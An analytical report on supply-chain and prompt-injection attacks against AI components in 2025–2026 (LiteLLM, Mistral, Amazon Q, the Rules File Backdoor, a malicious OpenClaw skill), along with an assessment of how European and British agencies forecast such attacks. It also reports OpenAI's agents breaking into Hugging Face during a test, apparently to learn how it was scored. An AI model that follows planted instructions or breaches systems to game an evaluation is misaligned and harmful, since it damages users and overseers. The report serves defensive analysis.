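The infected npm packages were available for about three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May. They did no harm because the code meant to start the malware looked for it under the wrong file name, according to an advisory in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

CERT-EU relays Microsoft's finding that malware in the infected PyPI package stole credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program loaded the library. The malware avoided computers with Russian language settings and could damage systems in Israel or Iran. CERT-EU does not name any customer who installed the package. The case shows that attackers reached a European AI developer, but the evidence comes from the company and Microsoft, so the case's grade is "exploited somewhere".

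### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM began replacing its long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones and adding digital signatures so that users could check where a release came from. These measures protect users if an attacker steals a token and uploads a release from another computer, but not if the attacker controls the official pipeline. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published an infected version on 21 October.

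LiteLLM initially reported that the attacker had used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records that would have helped investigators. Requiring a second person to approve each release offers little protection when the attacker also controls that person's account.

The company suspected that the attacker had found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation that anyone could reach over the internet. It said that in certain situations the coding assistant Claude Code includes a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM may then record. If this is right, the ordinary use of one AI product helped the attacker compromise another. But LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so this explanation is provisional.

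The infected LiteLLM package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and infected container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) were available for just over two and a half hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. It searched for cloud keys and for login files belonging to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and it tried to read credentials stored in LiteLLM's database.

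About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen AWS keys and checking whether they gave access to language models on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents them out. In a few cases the attacker also looked up the victim's user accounts and permissions. Help Net Security does not name the victims, but Wiz's observations leave little doubt that some organisations lost working keys. They are also the best evidence in any of these cases that an attacker wanted access to AI models in particular.

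### Hidden instructions for coding assistants

The Rules File Backdoor, which ENISA cites, uses text in coding assistants' configuration files, whereas the infected versions of Nx, LiteLLM and Mistral's libraries all contained ordinary malicious code. Programmers often copy these configuration files from public collections. In March 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated that an attacker could add instructions to them in invisible characters. The assistant would then insert unsafe code into a project, while a programmer who opened the configuration file would see only harmless advice, such as how to name variables. Pillar Security did not report a victim.

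In July 2025, someone got a malicious prompt into a released version of Amazon's Q coding extension, an AI assistant for programmers. The prompt contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the version and said that no customers were harmed because a mistake in the added code had prevented it from running.

The second case involves OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with downloadable "skills", which consist mainly of written instructions. CERT-EU's brief for May 2026 relays a report on a skill called DeepSeek-Claw, which tricked developers and AI agents into following installation steps that put malware on the computer. As in Pillar Security's demonstration, the attack could work because an AI system followed planted text. But this skill was malicious from the start, and it could also deceive people directly.

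Neither case used invisible text in a team's configuration file, so the Rules File Backdoor should keep the grade "demonstrated". "Exploited somewhere" is now a reasonable grade for the broader practice of planting instructions for coding assistants and agents, although neither case has a named victim.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face can be counted as an AI target because a model hub is part of the AI development pipeline. But if METR is right about the motive, the break-in probably had little to do with the models that Hugging Face hosts. None of the European reports discussed here assesses the break-in.

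### What makes a supply-chain attack an AI attack?

The definition used here counts attacks on the components of AI systems, and it makes more sense to include only components made for AI work. LiteLLM and Mistral's libraries then qualify, but Trivy and Nx do not. Taken literally, the definition would be too broad, because it would cover Trivy, which was used to build LiteLLM, as well as GitHub and Linux, which AI developers also depend on.

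TeamPCP probably did not choose LiteLLM mainly because of its connection to AI. Its earlier victims were makers of security tools, and three days after LiteLLM it compromised telnyx, a library for telephone services. It seems to have used whatever credentials it had. In the Ultralytics case, which PyPI has also analysed, attackers took over a library for image-recognition models in December 2024 and used it to mine cryptocurrency. They wanted the victims' computing power, and the library's connection to AI was incidental.

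The narrowest standard is whether the attack depended on a model following the attacker's text. It would exclude every case with a confirmed victim.

| Case | Component made for AI? | Did the attackers seek model access or AI data? | Did it depend on a model? | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | No | Not mainly | No | Over 1,700 users |
| European Commission, March 2026 | No | No sign of it | No | The Commission and possibly other EU bodies |
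| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Model keys were among the stolen data | No | Mercor |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | No | Mistral |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Unnamed organisations |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | None, according to Amazon |
| OpenClaw skill, May 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Partly | None named |

Five of these seven cases count as attacks on AI if they are classified by the component attacked, but at most two do if the attack has to depend on a model. The first standard is better for judging whether AI companies should worry about their suppliers, and the second for judging whether AI has created new ways to break in. These cases give much less cause for alarm on the second question.

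Organisations that collect incidents do not agree on this either. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, includes the LiteLLM case because it involved AI systems and their development or use. That explanation is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view. By contrast, CERT-EU's brief for May labels the attack on Mistral's library only as "technology". It labels three items "artificial intelligence": the OpenClaw skill, a campaign that imitated the installation pages of Gemini and Claude Code, and an Anthropic project that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Someone searching the brief by that label would miss the attack on Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI companies.

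The number of attacks on AI in a report depends as much on the unit of counting as on how each attack is labelled. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm might add one attack to a yearly total if counted as a single campaign. Counted by package, it would add more than 160, of which at least four belonged to Mistral. The choice of unit could therefore make attacks on AI appear rare or appear to have suddenly multiplied.

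## Forecasts: what agencies expect to happen to AI systems

Agencies also predict attacks on AI systems, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check. The firmest comes from Britain's NCSC, which wrote on 7 May 2025 that attackers would "almost certainly" exploit AI connected to company systems. Agencies in the EU have mostly been vaguer, and some of their statements would have been true whatever happened.

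### The NCSC's assessment to 2027

Organisations increasingly connect AI to their internal systems, their data and the computers that run machinery, and each connection gives attackers another route to try. The NCSC is therefore almost certain that the spread of AI gives attackers more to attack, particularly in critical national infrastructure, and almost certain that they will exploit this exposure. The key judgements at the front of the assessment include the increased exposure but not the expectation that attackers will exploit it.

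The NCSC assessment says four techniques are "already capable" of getting an attacker through an AI system to the systems behind it: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks. Researchers' demonstrations would be enough to support this claim, and the agency does not name a case in which an attacker had used any of the four.

The NCSC does not tie any of its sources to a particular judgement, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from classified intelligence. One clue is that the agency says it uses its probability phrases for every assessment, judgement or prediction, but the sentence about the four techniques has none. By that rule, the sentence is a statement of fact, while the claim that attackers will exploit AI systems is a judgement by the agency's analysts.

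According to *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, British government analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement, which concerns how sound its basis is rather than how probable the event is. The NCSC's assessment has no confidence ratings, so readers can't tell whether the agency based its very high estimate of the chance of exploitation on secret evidence or only on the reasoning that attackers target systems that give them access.

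Another key judgement is that insufficient security will "almost certainly" increase the opportunity for attackers to misuse AI. In support, the NCSC sensibly warns that developers may rush a model to market before securing it, send data with weak encryption, store credentials badly or collect more user information than they need. But the prediction adds very little, because poorly secured systems give attackers more opportunity almost by definition.

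### What "likely" means in numbers

The NCSC and CERT-EU use different scales. CERT-EU's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Framework* follows the guidelines of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The FIRST column below comes from FIRST's *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, except for the top and bottom entries, which are inferred from the ranges next to them.

| Phrase | NCSC | FIRST |
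|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Not a separate step |
| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% | Above 90% |
| Likely | About 55 to 75% | 60 to 90% |
| Even chance | Not a separate step | 40 to 60% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Not a separate step |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% | 10 to 40% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% | Below 10% |
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Not a separate step |

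Comparing the agencies' terms directly can mislead, because an event with an 85% chance is "highly likely" on the British scale but only "likely" on FIRST's. FIRST also warns that its percentages express how the terms relate to each other and are not quantitative probabilities, so 60 to 90% is a fair guide to what CERT-EU means by "likely" but not a calculated estimate.

### An observation and a forecast in one sentence

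A single sentence in ANSSI's summary of 4 February 2026 contains both an observation and a forecast about training-data poisoning:

- "aucun incident n'a été porté à la connaissance de l'ANSSI" (no incident has been brought to ANSSI's attention)
- "il existe un risque de manipulation" (there is a risk of manipulation)

Only the first half of ANSSI's sentence can be checked, because a single reported incident would have made it false. The second half gives no date or probability, and a risk can exist for decades without anything happening. A journalist who shortened the sentence to "ANSSI warns of data poisoning" would leave out what the agency knows and keep only the claim that can't be checked.

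ANSSI's other forward-looking statements about AI as a target mostly describe what could happen under certain conditions. For example, if an organisation has not strictly isolated its AI system, an attacker who compromises it could reach the data it processes and damage connected systems. This is plausible, but ANSSI does not say how likely it is or when it might happen.

ANSSI is slightly more definite about AI as a tool. It considers it plausible that skilled attackers, as their command of AI grows, could fully or almost fully automate an attack in the short or medium term. According to the foreword, the threat needs regular reassessment because uses of AI are changing so fast. That is a reasonable excuse for not giving dates, but readers have to guess when a statement has gone out of date.

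### CERT-EU on connected online services

CERT-EU's report on 2025, published on 8 April 2026, ends with five expectations for 2026. One is that supply-chain attackers will "likely" go beyond code libraries and target the connections between online services. It names APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), extensions from online marketplaces, and OAuth grants.

With an OAuth grant, a user lets one service act on their account at another without sharing the password. For example, an engineering firm might let an AI note-taking service read its calendar and mail. The note-taking company then holds a token for the firm's mailbox, and a thief who steals it can read the mail without breaking into the firm. Many workplace assistants depend on connections like this, although CERT-EU does not mention AI in this forecast. In its five expectations, CERT-EU discusses AI only as a tool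 that it thinks will "very likely" continue to make deception cheaper and more convincing.

CERT-EU's supply-chain forecast extends a pattern that had already begun. In 2025 attackers stole tokens from the Salesloft Drift chatbot, and a different group phoned employees and persuaded them to approve malicious apps in their companies' Salesforce accounts. The phone campaign affected more than 90 organisations. CERT-EU directly observed slightly fewer supply-chain compromises in 2025 than in 2024, so it was predicting a change in method more than a rise in numbers.

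The report judges it "likely", meaning a chance of 60 to 90%, that supply-chain attacks will deepen. The CERT-EU blog post that announced the report the same day omits "likely" and says they "will deepen".

### ENISA and the BSI

ENISA published its 2026 edition, which covers 2025, on 22 September 2026. In the summary, ENISA writes that several of 2025's dynamics are likely to persist into the next reporting period. If that period is calendar year 2026, nearly three quarters of it had passed when the forecast appeared.

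The forecast is also very hard to get wrong. Suppose ENISA had ten dynamics in mind, each with only an independent even chance of persisting. The probability that at least three would persist is 1 − 56/1,024, or about 95%.

ENISA's more specific expectations concern AI as a tool. According to Professional Security, ENISA concludes that AI is likely to further accelerate several of the trends it describes. Help Net Security reports that ENISA expects advanced models to assist with more stages of an attack, and that threat groups may experiment with systems that carry out parts of an attack with little human involvement. The statements that the same article relays about AI as a target concern only the present.

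ENISA published a separate note in July 2026, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. Its clearest forecast, which concerns attackers' tools, is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, "may" match the leading models within 9 to 12 months (ENISA, 2026). It is too early to check this, since 9 to 12 months from publication is April to July 2027. Even then, the word "may" would make it difficult to call the forecast wrong.

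The note also states that attackers are "increasingly" compromising the AI and software supply chain. ENISA gives no figure or source for this observation, and its two examples, a trusted software update and a compromised open-source dependency, are not specific to AI. The infections of LiteLLM in March and of Mistral's libraries in May fit the description, but because ENISA combines AI with all other software, its statement would be true even if attacks on AI components had not increased.

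Germany's BSI makes the least testable forecast. A late-2025 slide by Martin Pasbrig includes attacks on AI systems in an outlook but doesn't describe the attacks or give a date or probability.

### What had come true by December 2026?

The table lists only expectations that concern, or could include, AI as a target. It includes ANSSI's February 2025 judgement about classic attacks on AI systems because that was also a forecast.

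| Agency and date | What it expected | Horizon | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, February 2025 | Classic attacks more credible than attacks specific to AI | Near future | None given | Came true, as far as anyone can see |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Attackers will exploit AI connected to company systems | 2027 | About 95% or more | Came true for two of four techniques |
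| BSI, late 2025 | Attacks on AI systems | None | None given | Too vague to score |
| ANSSI, February 2026 | A risk that attackers manipulate training data | None | None given | Cannot be scored |
| CERT-EU, April 2026 | Supply-chain attacks reach connected online services | 2026 | 60 to 90% | Partly true for AI products |
| ENISA, September 2026 | Several dynamics of 2025 persist | Next reporting period | "Likely" | Too vague to score |

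#### The NCSC

Attackers have exploited software vulnerabilities in AI products, including Langflow, and have taken over AI libraries. The breach at Mercor fits the NCSC's description best, because a credential stolen through an infected AI library reportedly gave access to the company's private network. Attackers have also attempted direct and indirect prompt injection, but there is no confirmed case of an attacker using either to reach an organisation's systems. The forecast still counts as correct, because the NCSC did not claim that attackers would use all four techniques.

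The forecast was also easy to make. CISA listed the Langflow flaw as exploited in the same month that the NCSC published its assessment, so attackers had already begun to do what the NCSC predicted. The key judgement that the forecast supports is about Britain. If the forecast is also read as being about Britain, it is unconfirmed, because Mercor is American and Mistral is French. British companies probably installed the infected versions of LiteLLM too, but none has said so publicly.

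The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the NCSC scores (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. But the score doesn't account for how obvious the outcome was. Somebody who gave a 95% chance that it would rain in Manchester in 2026 would get the same score.

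#### CERT-EU

Most of the known attacks on AI components in 2026 went through code libraries, the older method that CERT-EU expected attackers to go beyond. The malicious OpenClaw skill is closer to the forecast because it resembles a marketplace extension. In October, the attacker who infected LiteLLM reportedly used engineers' GitHub tokens, but only to publish another infected library. None of the 2026 AI cases described above clearly involved a stolen OAuth grant between two online services.

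This is a harsh test, because CERT-EU's forecast covered all software and may have been more accurate for other software. Its next yearly report should allow a fairer test. The framework lists AI software among the products whose targeting CERT-EU tracks, so attacks on AI products used by the EU's institutions could appear in its data. But CERT-EU might again classify an attack that used an AI assistant's token as abuse of cloud services, as it did with Drift.

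#### ANSSI

ANSSI's judgement of February 2025 gives no probability, but it is the most impressive of these forecasts because it compared two possibilities and would have looked wrong if classic attacks had been rare. The confirmed victims of attacks on AI components were compromised through stolen tokens and ordinary malicious code, and training-data poisoning still has no confirmed victim. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a poisoned model is much harder to detect.

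#### A forecast that somebody could check

The forecasts that cannot be scored lack a deadline, a probability or an event that an outsider could recognise. A checkable forecast might read: "There is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, a European agency will confirm that prompt injection against a workplace assistant led to the theft of an organisation's files." (The 30% is invented.) An agency that published ten such forecasts a year would soon learn whether its analysts overestimate or underestimate threats. One reason agencies prefer to say what "could" happen may be that more specific forecasts would sometimes be publicly wrong.

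The NCSC made a more testable forecast about AI as a tool. It judged it unlikely (about a 25 to 35% chance) that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. Four months later, according to CERT-EU, an attacker with reported links to China directed an AI system against 30 organisations and achieved autonomous intrusion in a few cases. This may not count as "end-to-end" or "advanced", and even if it does, it would not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

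### Attacks on AI or attacks with AI?

The NCSC, ENISA and CERT-EU emphasize attackers' use of AI more than attacks on AI, which suggests that they consider attackers' use the greater threat. None of the five agencies explicitly ranks the two in these documents.

The NCSC gives the clearest reasons for emphasising attacks that use AI over attacks on AI systems. It considers it "highly likely" (80 to 90%) that the most significant development will be AI that helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has already shrunk to days, and AI will almost certainly shorten it further, while many organisations are slow to install updates. Attackers can use such tools against organisations that have never bought an AI product. The emphasis also partly reflects the scope of the NCSC's assessment, which is explicitly about the use of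 AI in intrusions. The agency considers both threats almost certain, so the emphasis does not reflect a difference in probability.

ENISA's reasons are similar. Its July note lists eight challenges, though it announces seven, and the last is the compromise of the AI and software supply chain. The others mostly concern the large number of newly found vulnerabilities and how quickly organisations can fix them. ENISA's message had not changed by November, judging by the headline of Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's account of its two-yearly assessment, which describes AI as something attackers use.

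CERT-EU bases its expectations on what it recorded in 2025, which included cases of AI-assisted deception but hardly any attacks on AI systems. ANSSI covers attackers' use of AI before attacks on AI systems and at greater length, but does not say that the former matters more. The BSI's slide lists the two side by side.

The reasons for this order are good for now, but they depend on how much access organisations give their AI systems. A hidden instruction could do more harm to a company that lets an assistant approve payments than to one that uses it to summarise mail. The two threats can also occur together, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
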